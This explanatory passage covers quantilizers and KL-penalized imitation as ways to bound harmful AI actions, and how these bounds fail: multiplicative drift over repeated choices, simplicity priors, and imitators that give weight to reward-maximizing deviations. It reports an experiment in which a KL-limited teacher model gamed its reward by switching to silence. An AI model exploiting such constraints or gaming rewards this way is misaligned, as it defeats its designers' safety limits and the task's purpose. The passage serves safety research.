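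A 0.1-quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times the baseline's, even for kinds of harm the designer didn't foresee. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100.

Suppose human technicians at the hospital shut down the whole network in one case out of 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000 cases, however short or fast the command is. An agent with a Kt penalty would do it every time, unless the designer had made the failure count against it.

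The bound also covers delegation. If technicians hand the job to an unrestricted optimizer once in a million cases, the 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. The designer doesn't have to define a subagent or measure its computation, as long as delegation is rare in the baseline.

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they have to choose repeatedly. One reason is that the factors by which they can raise each action's probability above the baseline multiply across choices. Suppose a disaster requires six actions in a row, each with a baseline probability of 1/10. The baseline produces the whole sequence with a probability of one in a million. But a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one action at a time could take all six with certainty, if each looks best at the time.

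The baseline is also hard to choose. Taylor et al. point out that a random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be good enough to solve the task. Using one of the priors from algorithmic information theory as the baseline would bring back the preference for short programs. If the best plan is 10 bits long and has a baseline probability of 2^(-10), it fills the top 2^(-10) of the distribution by itself, so a quantilizer set to that fraction would always choose it, whatever its side effects.

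A baseline learned from human behavior can have a similar weakness. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study agents that maximize reward while staying close to a model that imitates people. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which is the average, over what the agent does, of the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of doing it and the model's. Developers of language models commonly use KL penalties.

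The proof concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. For every program that predicts human behavior, a slightly longer one predicts the same behavior until some new event occurs, then maximizes reward. No evidence can distinguish the two before the event. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. The imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about one in a million to behavior that no human would show, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise this to one in 10,000. More training data helps very slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

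Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited the total KL divergence from the original model over a whole conversation. With the looser of two limits, the teacher used much of its allowance early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, which gave a steady neutral score. After the switch, silence added little to the divergence, because an imitator readily continues a simple pattern. Another language model preferred the original model's teaching to the trained agent's in 89% of comparisons.

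The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because this teacher was not dangerous and the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximizing reward. But silence also takes about as little computation as any behavior can, so a penalty on tokens would have pushed the agent towards it, as the flaw in its baseline did.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the human gives it. If the true model is among them, an action the human would never take gets a probability of zero, so an agent with a finite KL limit can't take it. The plausible models often disagree, which leaves some probability unassigned, and the agent then asks a person for help. The chance of asking goes to zero over time. But the imitator is intractable, and nobody has yet found a practical approximation to test.
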